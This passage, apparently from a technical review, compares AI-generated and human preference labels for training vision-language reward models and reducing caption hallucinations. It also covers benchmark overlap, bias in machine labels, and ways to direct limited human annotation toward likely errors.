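RLAIF-V compares human and AI labels by training LLaVA-1.5 on prompts from RLHF-V in three ways. With the human corrections, 28.5% of its descriptions named an absent object, compared with 10.1% when the 34-billion-parameter model labelled LLaVA's own answers. This comparison isn't fair because, as the researchers point out, the corrections concerned other models' mistakes. The third version used human-annotated responses as the better answers in the AI-labelled pairs. The figure was 25.7%, although these responses were more accurate, and the researchers suspect that differences in style interfered with training. The origin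 of the text may therefore have mattered more than who judged it. Adding RLHF-V's human labels to the AI labels reduced hallucinations further, so the human labels were still useful.

### Checkers and reward models trained on AI labels

Xiao and colleagues, whose machine-made labels cost an eighth of the estimated price of human ones, used commercial models only for the first batch. GPT-4 and GPT-4V marked false sentences, explained each error and rated its severity from 1 (a minor detail) to 3 (an error that changes the whole scene). The researchers then trained an open vision-language model to do the same. This model flagged errors in new answers, and LLaVA rewrote the answers to remove them. Each original answer and its rewrite formed a preference pair.

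People had already done some of this work. For image descriptions, GPT-4 relied on the objects, attributes and positions that crowd workers had recorded for Visual Genome, an older dataset. These annotations supplied facts that GPT-4 might have gotten wrong from the image alone.

The trained checker was right about 85.6% of the claims in MHaluBench, compared with 81.9% for the best system based on GPT-4V. The agreement between MHaluBench's graduate annotators suggests that each was wrong about 5% of the time, so the checker made roughly three times as many mistakes. Its labels were still useful. The share of LLaVA's descriptions that named an absent object fell from 46.3% to 6.7% after ordinary DPO on the checker's pairs, but only to 42.1% when LLaVA rewrote its answers without being told where the errors were. Descriptions also mentioned slightly fewer of the objects they should have covered,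 down from 51.0% to 47.8%. Errors about relationships and actions improved least, partly because the training pairs contained few of them.

Weighting errors by severity lowered the rate further, from 6.7% to 5.3%. The method multiplies the rejected answer's term in the DPO loss by the average severity per sentence. If the only error in the four-sentence tram caption is a red leash rated 1, the weight is 0.25. If the only error is an invented dog rated 3, the weight is 0.75. Both weights are below 1, so the method penalizes either caption less than ordinary DPO does, and the reduction is larger for the leash.

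AI labels can also train a conventional reward model, although published examples often mix them with human ones. *Skywork-VL Reward* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combined GPT-4o's judgements, the RLAIF-V data, a set of text-only preferences and about 50,000 human comparisons of answers to science and mathematics problems. Filtering left about 190,000 pairs. On VL-RewardBench, the resulting 7-billion-parameter model scored about 7 points higher than GPT-4o, one of the main sources of its training labels.

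Some of Skywork-VL Reward's lead over GPT-4o may come from overlap between its training data and the benchmark. Li and colleagues found that RLAIF-V overlaps with 326 of the 1,247 pairs in VL-RewardBench. On those pairs, models fine-tuned on RLAIF-V scored about 80%, while models not trained on it scored 60% to 64%. On the remaining pairs, the advantage disappeared. If Skywork-VL Reward gained as much from the overlap, its overall score would be 4 to 5 points too high, which is more than half of its lead.

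The cleanest comparison with a reward model trained on human labels comes from generated images. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4V rate images on four qualities, then used the ratings to train a reward model with the same architecture as ImageReward, which was trained on human choices. The new model predicted people's choices better on all three test sets, including ImageReward's own (66.3% against 65.1%). But it was trained on 1.2 million choices, nearly nine times as many as ImageReward. By the noise formula, that much extra data would make up for random errors in up to a third of GPT-4V's labels, even if the human labels were perfect. The result therefore shows that AI labels can produce a better reward model when there are many more of them, but not that each label is as good as a human one.

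### Changing one fact in a correct caption

Edited captions need no judge. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li and colleagues used a program to alter published captions written by people. Most edits replaced a colour, number, size or spatial word, so that "red fence" became "blue fence". Others added the end of another caption, or reordered the sentences and dropped some. Dropping sentences creates omissions, which claim-by-claim checks can't detect. The program built 22,000 pairs in 10 seconds on one processor core.

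The edits have to concern the same image. In an idealised version of the training objective, the best possible score for a text is, apart from a constant and a scale factor,

log (probability of the text as a real caption / probability of the text as a rejected one).

Suppose that 90% of real captions get one fact right, whatever the image. If the rejected texts are captions of other images, 90% of those are also right about their own images. Accuracy then affects both probabilities equally and cancels out, so the score only measures whether the topic fits the picture. A caption that says the leash is red scores as high as one that says it is blue. If the program instead creates the rejected texts by reversing the fact in each caption, the correct version scores ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2 higher, even though one original in ten was wrong.

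The same problem appeared in an experiment where a model trained only on captions of other images learned to tell its training pairs apart 99% of the time but scored 55.9% on Multimodal RewardBench, slightly below the untrained model's 56.3%.

The reward model is a linear scorer. A frozen vision-language model processes the image and the answer, and the scorer takes the model's internal numbers at one layer, averages them across tokens, and multiplies each average by a learned weight. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, requires training only 2,048 weights. The best layer was always below the last one, by 4 layers in the smallest model and 12 in the largest, and choosing it added 5.8 points of accuracy for a mid-sized model. The researchers used the labels in Multimodal RewardBench to choose the layer, so they needed some human judgements, although not for training.

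They then compared 15,000 edited captions with 15,000 RLAIF-V pairs. The VL-RewardBench column leaves out pairs that overlap with RLAIF-V, and the other column covers the five categories the researchers consider a fair test of the scorer.

| Training | Multimodal RewardBench | VL-RewardBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear scorer, captions with one word changed | 57.4% | 74.7% |
| Linear scorer, RLAIF-V pairs | 54.4% | 67.2% |
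| Whole language model fine-tuned on RLAIF-V pairs | 61.3% | 72.7% |

Li and colleagues put the advantage of edited captions over RLAIF-V pairs at 3 to 5 points when the number of pairs is equal. Models had labelled the RLAIF-V pairs too, so this doesn't show that edited captions are better than human labels. The edited captions also contained about 2.4 times as much text. When the researchers trained the language model as well as the scorer, the RLAIF-V pairs overtook edited captions on one benchmark and came close on the other. Edited captions are therefore most attractive when the developer wants to train very little of the model.

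The errors a program inserts may not resemble those a policy makes. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *RE-ALIGN* that simple edits produce unnatural hallucinations. In their method, a model removes the key facts from a caption and fills the gaps while looking at a similar photograph, which produces a plausible description of the wrong scene. Training LLaVA-1.5 on pairs of original and altered captions improved its scores only slightly, from 85.1% to 85.2% on the hardest questions in POPE and from 46.3% to 47.6% on HallusionBench, another test of hallucination. More natural errors may help more with long descriptions, which these tests don't cover.

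### One benchmark score, two different rewards

Li and colleagues also found that a benchmark score is a poor guide to what a reward model has learned. They sorted the edited captions by how much each edit lowered the score from CLIP, an older model that measures how well a text fits an image. They trained one scorer on the edits with the largest drop and another on those with almost none. The two scored almost the same on the five categories of Multimodal RewardBench, at 59.7% and 60.3%. On the hallucination pairs in VL-RewardBench, however, the first scored 72.0% and the second 78.4%. The first did better on reasoning, with 63.4% against 56.8%.

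CLIP reads only the first 77 tokens of a caption, and in 43% of pairs the edit came after that point. The researchers drew the group with almost no drop from these pairs, so the two scorers may have differed partly in whether they learned from errors near the beginning or end of a caption. Either way, Multimodal RewardBench didn't reveal the difference.

A scorer that can spot a planted error evidently can't necessarily pick the most accurate of several captions written by a policy, which is a harder test. The scorers preferred a caption to a copy with one error added at least 93% of the time. But when an 8-billion-parameter model with a scorer trained on edited captions chose the best of 16 real captions, about 40% of its choices named an absent object, compared with 39% for random choice. The policy's default caption, made by always taking the most probable next token, did slightly better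 at 37%.

### Learning from the policy's own mistakes

A detector can label the policy's own captions. ViGoR's detector searched the image, whereas Li and colleagues compared each caption with the objects recorded for its COCO photograph. They paired captions that passed with captions that failed, added pairs of right and wrong answers to questions, and retrained the small scorer on the resulting 3,462 pairs.

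The captions chosen by the retrained scorer mentioned an absent object 32% of the time, 5.1 points less often than the default captions. On prompts left out of training, the improvement was 4.1 points. A perfect selector would have reduced the rate to about 8%, so the scorer achieved roughly a sixth of the possible improvement. The same check produced the labels and graded the result, so part of the gain might come from captions that avoid the listed objects.

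The retrained scorer got 61.5% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 67.9% for a scorer trained on edited captions. According to the paper's abstract, the retrained scorer did worse on every reward benchmark, but the detailed results show that this kind of retraining doesn't always lower accuracy. On the reasoning part of Multimodal RewardBench 2, the retrained scorer was slightly ahead, at 54.0% against 53.3%. With a 4-billion-parameter model, retraining raised the VL-RewardBench score from 68.0% to 69.0%.

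The same approach also worked for generated images. The detector OWLv2 checked whether each image had the right objects, numbers, colours and positions. A scorer trained on these labels then chose one of 12 images per prompt. Its choices passed the OWLv2 check 5.4 percentage points more often than random choices, which passed 76.5% of the time. The 95% interval for this gain is wide, from 0.5 to 10.3 points. The detector again both labelled the training pairs and graded the result.

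Benchmark accuracy does sometimes predict how well a judge chooses answers. Li and colleagues cite an earlier finding by VL-RewardBench's creators that, for judges that write out a verdict, benchmark accuracy correlated above 0.9 with best-of-n accuracy on difficult exam questions about images. A benchmark may rank weak and strong judges correctly on questions with one right answer, yet fail to separate similar scorers or predict how well they choose captions. In one of Li and colleagues' tests with hard questions, the 2-billion-parameter scorer chose better answers than the 8-billion-parameter one, the reverse of their order on VL-RewardBench. Picking the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability, with no reward training, worked about as well as using either scorer.

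### How well the judges do

The table gives agreement with benchmark labels. The figures for Multimodal RewardBench cover only its released pairs. Three of the four tasks in the second edition of Multimodal RewardBench involve generated or edited images.

| Judge | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | Second edition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 65.8% | 72.8% | 59.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 67.2% | 73.4% | – |
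| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 68.8% | – | – |
| Skywork-VL Reward | 73.1% | – | – |
| Linear scorer on Qwen3-VL, 32 billion parameters | 72.4% | 73.3% | 59.9% |
| The same Qwen3-VL model, asked for a verdict | – | – | 64.6% |

GPT-4o disagreed with the benchmark on about a third of the pairs in VL-RewardBench, so its overall verdicts are a poor substitute for careful human ones on difficult comparisons. But the three commercial judges in the table are from 2024, and newer ones may do much better. Ordinary training pairs are also easier, since benchmark designers choose pairs that are hard to judge. The linear scorer clearly beats GPT-4o only on VL-RewardBench, and on the second edition it does worse than the model it is built on. Its main advantage there is speed, because it processes each answer once without generating text.

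### Mistakes that models pass on

A developer can generate millions of AI labels, which reduces the effect of random errors but not of systematic ones. If GPT-4o prefers a certain style, a reward model trained on its choices will probably learn that preference. Wang and colleagues may have strengthened this effect by having GPT-4o write a new answer whenever the better one in a pair scored low or only slightly above the worse one. GPT-4o's style then became a clue to which answer was better, regardless of accuracy.

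Labels made without a judge can introduce biases too. Li and colleagues' edits left rejected captions only about 5% shorter than the originals on average. Yet two scorers from the same model family, trained with the same recipe, developed opposite length biases. The 2-billion-parameter scorer tended to prefer shorter answers (a correlation of −0.57 between score and length), and the 8-billion-parameter scorer longer ones (+0.44). On one category of Multimodal RewardBench where length reveals the correct answer, the smaller scorer got 99.8% right and the larger one 18.7%.

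Highly accurate labels can still have a harmful bias. In *Paying for Too Many Tokens?* (2026), Zhu and Gligorić had GPT-4o-mini classify the feelings of characters in 900 clips from the television series *Friends*. It was most accurate when it read only the dialogue, matching human labels on 61% of clips. But by those labels, main characters express negative feelings less often than supporting characters, while by the human labels they express them more often. The labels were for statistical analysis, but a reward model trained on labels with this kind of bias could also learn a false pattern.

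Developers can only find such patterns by comparing AI labels with something more reliable, which in all of this work is human judgement. The three reward benchmarks use human labels as the correct answers. People also judged the pairs and the final answers in RLAIF-V, and labelled the claims on which Xiao and colleagues tested their checker. If a model supplied the test labels instead, any mistake it shared with the AI labeller would be counted as correct.

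## Where does a limited amount of human effort help most?

Developers who rely on machine-made labels still need people to find the mistakes, but can rarely pay them to check everything. Human effort helps more if people mainly check the items that are probably wrong, or if models use their labels as a guide for labelling millions of other items. Developers can also use software to speed up each judgement, or train the reward model on artificial errors first so that it needs fewer human labels. The best evidence for the first two methods comes from text-only experiments. Researchers have tested the other two on text about images, but without training a policy on the resulting human labels.

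### Sending people the likely mistakes

Checking items at random wastes most of an annotator's time when most labels are already right. If a model labels 75% of preference pairs correctly and people check a random 6%, they correct only 0.06 × 0.25 = 1.5% of the labels.

For text only, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, used a reward model to find the pairs that a language model had probably mislabelled. Their method is a loop:

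1. GPT-4o labels every pair, following a description of the task and of what makes a good answer.
2. The researchers train a reward model on these labels and use it to score the same pairs. For each pair, they compute Δ = r(labelled better) − r(labelled worse).
3. They sort the pairs by Δ. A high Δ means that the label fits the patterns the reward model found in the other labels, so it is probably right. A Δ near or below zero means that it fits poorly.
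4. Where Δ is strongly negative, they swap the label without asking anyone. People label a batch of the pairs that come next in the ranking.
5. They train a new reward model on the people's labels, each repeated four times, and on machine labels from the more reliable part of the ranking. Then they return to step 2.

The researchers set the cut-offs at sharp bends in the sorted curve. For example, if the curve bends at Δ = 2 near the top, they treat labels with Δ above 2 as reliable and swap those with Δ below −2.

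The researchers ran the loop on a random quarter of each dataset, and people labelled 4% of that quarter in each round. The last reward model then labelled the whole dataset. On the HH-RLHF conversations, human labels for 6% of the full dataset (about 9,700 pairs) raised accuracy on held-out pairs from 74.7% to 89.6%. On TL;DR, a set of summaries of Reddit posts, human labels for 7% raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. The human share was larger within the quarter used for the loop, where people labelled about one in four pairs.

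The same number of randomly chosen human labels added only about 1 point on HH-RLHF, but another test suggests that selection does little by itself. With GPT-4o mini as the first labeller, five rounds of the full method raised accuracy from 75.0% to 87.7%. When Xu and colleagues still chose the likely mistakes for human labelling but neither repeated the human labels nor left out doubtful machine ones, accuracy reached 75.8%, compared with 75.7% with no human labels at all. A few thousand corrections evidently have little effect if tens of thousands of machine labels outweigh them.

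The experiment doesn't include a reward model trained on the 9,700 human labels alone. Such a model could be a strong competitor, because the accuracy of text reward models rises slowly with more data.

The researchers also trained policies with DPO. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared each policy's answers from before and after DPO. The table shows how often Claude preferred the answers from after DPO.

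| Labels for DPO | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o and random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o and selected human labels, after the loop | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The selected labels beat the full human set by about two points, which is near the limit of what chance could produce with 4,000 test prompts.

Xu and colleagues used no live annotators. They simulated them with human labels from the public datasets, after changing many of those labels. They trained a reward model on all the original labels and reversed those that it contradicted, 25% in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. Policies trained on the altered labels did better, so many of the original labels they reversed were probably wrong. But the change also favours the method, because the simulated annotators now give only answers that a reward model can predict.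 The researchers explain that without this change, human mistakes get mixed up with the hard pairs that the method selects and can spread through later rounds. Real annotators make most of their mistakes on hard pairs, so a developer should expect a smaller gain.

### Routing items with images

For images combined with text, the closest evidence comes from classification. Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *CrowdAgent*, had models label each item first and combined their answers into a probability for each category. The system then picked a varied subset of the items with the least certain labels for human checking, so that people wouldn't see many near-copies.

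One task was to sort crisis-related images and text into humanitarian categories. In each of three human rounds, people labelled 5% of the items, and accuracy rose by 2.7 to 2.9 points. If those labels were all correct and affected no other items, 54% to 59% of the items people received had been mislabelled. Before the first human round, a random item had a 21% chance of being mislabelled, so selection found almost three times as many mistakes as choosing items at random would have. By the third round, it found more than four times as many. The human rounds covered 15% of the items and cost $8.10 of the $12.43 total.

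When the first labeller is weak, people's labels are more useful as training data than as corrections. In COVID-19 diagnosis, GPT-4o mini got 66.6% of the cases right, and a routing system that sent 5% of the cases to people and the rest to a language model reached 68.6%. Correcting 5% of the cases can add at most 5 percentage points unless a model is also trained on the corrections. Small models trained on human labels for 5% of the cases reached 92.6% to 94.6%, and the full system of Qin and colleagues reached 98.2%. None of these systems trained a reward model, and picking a category is easier than judging a long caption.

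### A few human labels that guide millions

Liu and colleagues had people verify fewer than 500,000 text-only preference pairs, and used them to curate a final set of 26 million. The number people verified may be much lower than 500,000, because the team produced 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total.

In the first stage, they tested the current reward model on the human-verified pairs and looked for its weak points. For each verified pair, they retrieved similar unverified ones. The number was

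k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5, and ⌈8(1 − p)⌉ otherwise,

where p is the probability that the reward model gives to the human choice and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. A wrong prediction brings in eight new pairs, a hesitant one at p = 0.6 brings in four, and a confident one at p = 0.9 brings in one. Several language models then labelled the new pairs, with similar human-verified pairs in the prompt as examples. One human label can thus affect the reward model twice, by showing where it needs more data and by showing the judges how to label that data.

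The second stage involved no people. Two reward models, one of which was trained only on human-verified labels, filtered tens of millions of published pairs. Language models labelled some of the pairs where the reward models' choices differed from the published one.

To find out what the human labels contributed, the researchers repeated eight rounds of the first stage without them. The table shows average scores on reward benchmarks. Training on the same data without any checking gave an average of 72.2.

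| Who checks the pairs | Rejected pairs dropped | Rejected pairs swapped and kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models alone | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Models guided by human labels | 79.0 | 83.0 |

Reversing the labels of rejected pairs added 4 points when people guided the checking and almost nothing when they didn't. Reversing a label helps only if the original was wrong, and models alone were probably worse at telling mislabeled pairs from unclear ones.

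The most quoted result on quantity versus quality is that an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on about 290,000 curated pairs, or 1.8% of an early 16-million-pair version, beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. But those pairs came from the finished collection, which all the human checking had already shaped, so a developer who bought 290,000 pairs elsewhere couldn't expect the same result.

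The budgeting advice relies on this figure, so it is probably optimistic. Liu and colleagues split the cost into three parts:

cost = (price × number of human-verified pairs) + (price × number of guided machine labels) + (price × number of automatically filtered pairs)

One proposal puts the price at $0.50 per human label, $0.05 per guided label and $0.01 per filtered pair, and recommends around 100,000 human-verified pairs. Under this proposal, a developer would stop buying data when another million pairs raises the benchmark average by less than a set amount, such as 0.3 points. The example budget is $50,000, all of which would go on 100,000 human labels. The proposed alternative is 50,000 human labels, 500,000 guided labels and several million filtered pairs, but the first two already cost $50,000. A split that fits the budget would be 50,000 human labels ($25,000), 200,000 guided labels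 ($10,000) and 1.5 million filtered pairs ($15,000). Nobody has tested how well this split would work.

### Helping annotators find the errors

The quality of a human label also depends on the annotator's information and tools. In another of the text-only tests, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the reward model by 0.4 points, which is within the 0.6-point variation between batches of data. Notes on what a good answer required raised the gain to 1.1 points, and search engines and language models raised it to 3.2.

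For captions, much of the human work is finding the error. In *TLDR*, Fu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model that scores every token, so software can highlight the suspect words. They created the training data by using a language model to change a few words in correct captions, so no annotators had to mark the errors.

Three annotators then corrected machine-written captions. They took an average of 32.8 seconds per caption with highlighting and 110.7 seconds with only an overall verdict from an ordinary reward model. Each of them worked more than three times as fast with highlighting. At $16.50 an hour, highlighting would cut the cost of a correction from $0.51 to $0.15, which is half of what Sun and colleagues paid for a choice between two responses.

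Annotators who work faster with highlighting may miss errors that the software doesn't highlight. Annotators checked one another's corrections afterwards, but Fu and colleagues didn't compare the quality of corrections made with and without highlighting. The caption that illustrates their method has 160 words, which would take 40 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. If the captions in the test were about as long, annotators who finished in 33 seconds can't have read them in full, let alone checked every statement against the picture.

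The detector probably leaves many errors unmarked. It flagged hallucinations in only 0.23% of the sentences in GPT-4o's captions, while the people who checked GPT-5's captions for Saito and colleagues judged 6.5% of sentences false. Easier images could explain some of this 28-fold difference, but hardly all of it.

The harm from a missed error depends on how the developer uses the correction. If the original and corrected captions form a preference pair, the missed error appears in both, so it has little effect on which one the reward model learns to prefer. If the developer turns the correction into sentence labels, every false sentence the annotator missed is labeled true. These mistakes would be systematic, because the detector would miss the same kinds of error across captions.

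A developer could test whether highlighting distracts annotators from unmarked errors by planting errors in accurate captions and highlighting only some of them. Highlighting is a distraction if annotators catch fewer of the unmarked errors than they do in captions with no highlighting.

### Training on artificial errors first

Artificial errors can also reduce the number of human labels that a detector needs. In *Pre-Training Multimodal Hallucination Detectors with Corrupted Grounding Data*, Whitehead, Phillips and Hendryx (2024) used about 122,000 texts about images. An earlier project had linked phrases in these texts to parts of the images. A language model that couldn't see the images replaced many of the linked phrases with plausible alternatives. In the tram caption, for example, "a brown dog" might become "a small child".

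The researchers pre-trained vision-language models to find the replaced phrases, then fine-tuned them on captions that Gunjal and colleagues' annotators had marked for hallucinations. Each cell in the table gives the F1 score without this pre-training, then with it. A predicted passage counts as correct if the text it shares with the annotators' passage is at least half of all the text the two cover.

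| Base model | 500 human-marked captions | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-1.6, 13B | 18.0 → 25.3 | 18.6 → 23.4 | 31.5 → 31.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13B | 22.8 → 26.6 | 21.0 → 25.9 | 30.0 → 30.9 |
| LLaVA-1.6, 7B | 23.8 → 26.5 | 24.1 → 27.3 | 30.0 → 30.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7B | 21.8 → 25.2 | 19.4 → 26.2 | 29.6 → 30.4 |

On average, pre-training added 4.3 points with 500 human-marked captions, 4.9 with 1,000 and 0.6 with 10,000. The average score with pre-training and 500 captions was 25.9. Reaching that score without pre-training would take about 3,500 captions, if scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of the number of captions. This estimate is rough because the results vary by a couple of points for no clear reason, and several scores fell when the number of captions doubled from 500 to 1,000.

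The order of training mattered. When Whitehead and colleagues mixed the artificial errors with the human labels, the largest LLaVA-1.6 model scored only 11.8, 13.3 and 19.1 at the three sizes, worse than with no artificial errors. As in the text-only loop, a small number of human labels had too little influence when mixed into a much larger machine-made set. Training on the human labels last gave them more influence, as repeating them did for Xu and colleagues.

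Even the best detector located errors poorly. Newer models may also need less of this pre-training. On the simpler task of judging whole sentences, GPT-4o scored 79.6 with one example in its prompt and no fine-tuning, compared with 74.6 for a pre-trained detector. The experiment tested only detection, so it doesn't show whether pre-training the detector leads to a better policy.

### Twenty hours of an expert's time

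Suppose a developer has 10,000 pairs of captions and 20 hours of an expert's time. At three minutes per pair, the expert can judge 400. Two vision-language models have already judged every pair. They agree on 8,000 pairs, and 10% of those labels are wrong. They disagree on the other 2,000, where the developer uses the first model's choice, which is wrong half the time. That makes 800 + 1,000 = 1,800 wrong labels, or 18%. All of these numbers are assumptions, and the example also assumes that the expert never makes a mistake.

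| What the expert judges | Wrong labels found | Wrong labels left in the training data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 400 random pairs, then used for training | 72 | 1,728 |
| 400 pairs on which the models disagree | 200 | 1,600 |
| 400 random pairs, kept as a trusted test set | 72 | About 1,730 in the other 9,600 pairs |

Checking disputed pairs finds nearly three times as many mistakes as checking random ones, but it still removes only a ninth of all the mistakes. The developer could do more by discarding all 2,000 disputed pairs, which costs nothing. By the noise formula, the full set is worth 10,000 × (1 − 0.36)² ≈ 4,100 clean labels, while the 8,000 undisputed pairs alone are worth 8,000 × (1 − 0.2)² = 5,120. Adding back the 400 pairs that the expert judged raises the latter figure to about 5,500. The drawback is that disputed pairs are often close ones, and Wu's experiments suggest that reward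 models learn most from those.

The developer can use the test set to compare options, though it doesn't directly correct any labels. If better instructions for the models reduced the error rate from 18% to 12%, there would be 600 fewer wrong labels, three times as many as the expert could find by judging disputed pairs. If mistakes under the two sets of instructions are independent, the developer would identify the better instructions about 99% of the time using 400 trusted labels, but only about 77% of the time if the improvement were smaller, from 18% to 16%.

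A developer who has several judges, prompts or reward models to choose from should probably build the test set first. The test pairs have to be chosen at random and kept out of training. A test set of 400 disputed pairs would show an error rate of 50% but wouldn't measure errors on the other 8,000 pairs. After the developer has chosen, further hours are better spent on disputed pairs.

### Mistakes that the models are sure about

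In the same example, 800 of the 1,800 mistakes are in pairs on which the two models agree. The expert could spend 100 hours judging every disputed pair without seeing any of these 800 mistakes.

Any method that selects items by a model's uncertainty has this blind spot, and the loop that Xu and colleagues tested could make it worse. Suppose the first labeller nearly always mistakes blue leashes for red ones. The reward model learns to score captions with "red" higher, so these wrong labels get a high Δ and count as reliable. The few pairs that the labeller got right contradict this pattern. If their Δ is negative enough, the loop swaps them without human review, and the last correct labels are lost.

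The usual remedy is an audit, where people also judge a random sample of the items the models are confident about. If the expert spends 100 of the 400 judgements on undisputed pairs and 300 on disputed ones, the expected number of mistakes found falls from 200 to 160. In return, the developer learns that roughly 10% of the undisputed labels are wrong, give or take 6 points, and gets about ten examples to check for a pattern. If the expert had found no mistakes in the 100 pairs, the true rate would probably be below 3%.

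All three mixed systems include a check of this kind. Xu and colleagues ask people about a sample from the most confident region before the loop begins, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data. For HH-RLHF, that is at most 161 pairs, enough to notice that GPT-4o has badly misunderstood the task but not to find a mistake that affects one pair in a hundred. Liu and colleagues had people judge random samples of the pairs processed by their automatic filters. People agreed with 86% of the labels that the filters kept and 92% of those that the filters reversed, so about one in seven of the kept labels was still open to dispute. Qin and colleagues secretly mix items with known answers into the work, use them to measure each annotator and model, and never show them to the models as examples.

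An audit finds only the errors that the auditors can see. Liu and colleagues let their annotators use language models, which probably made the labels more accurate on average, but auditors who do the same may accept the confident mistakes that the audit is supposed to catch. Caption auditors can avoid this by judging each sentence against the image before they see any model's assessment of it.
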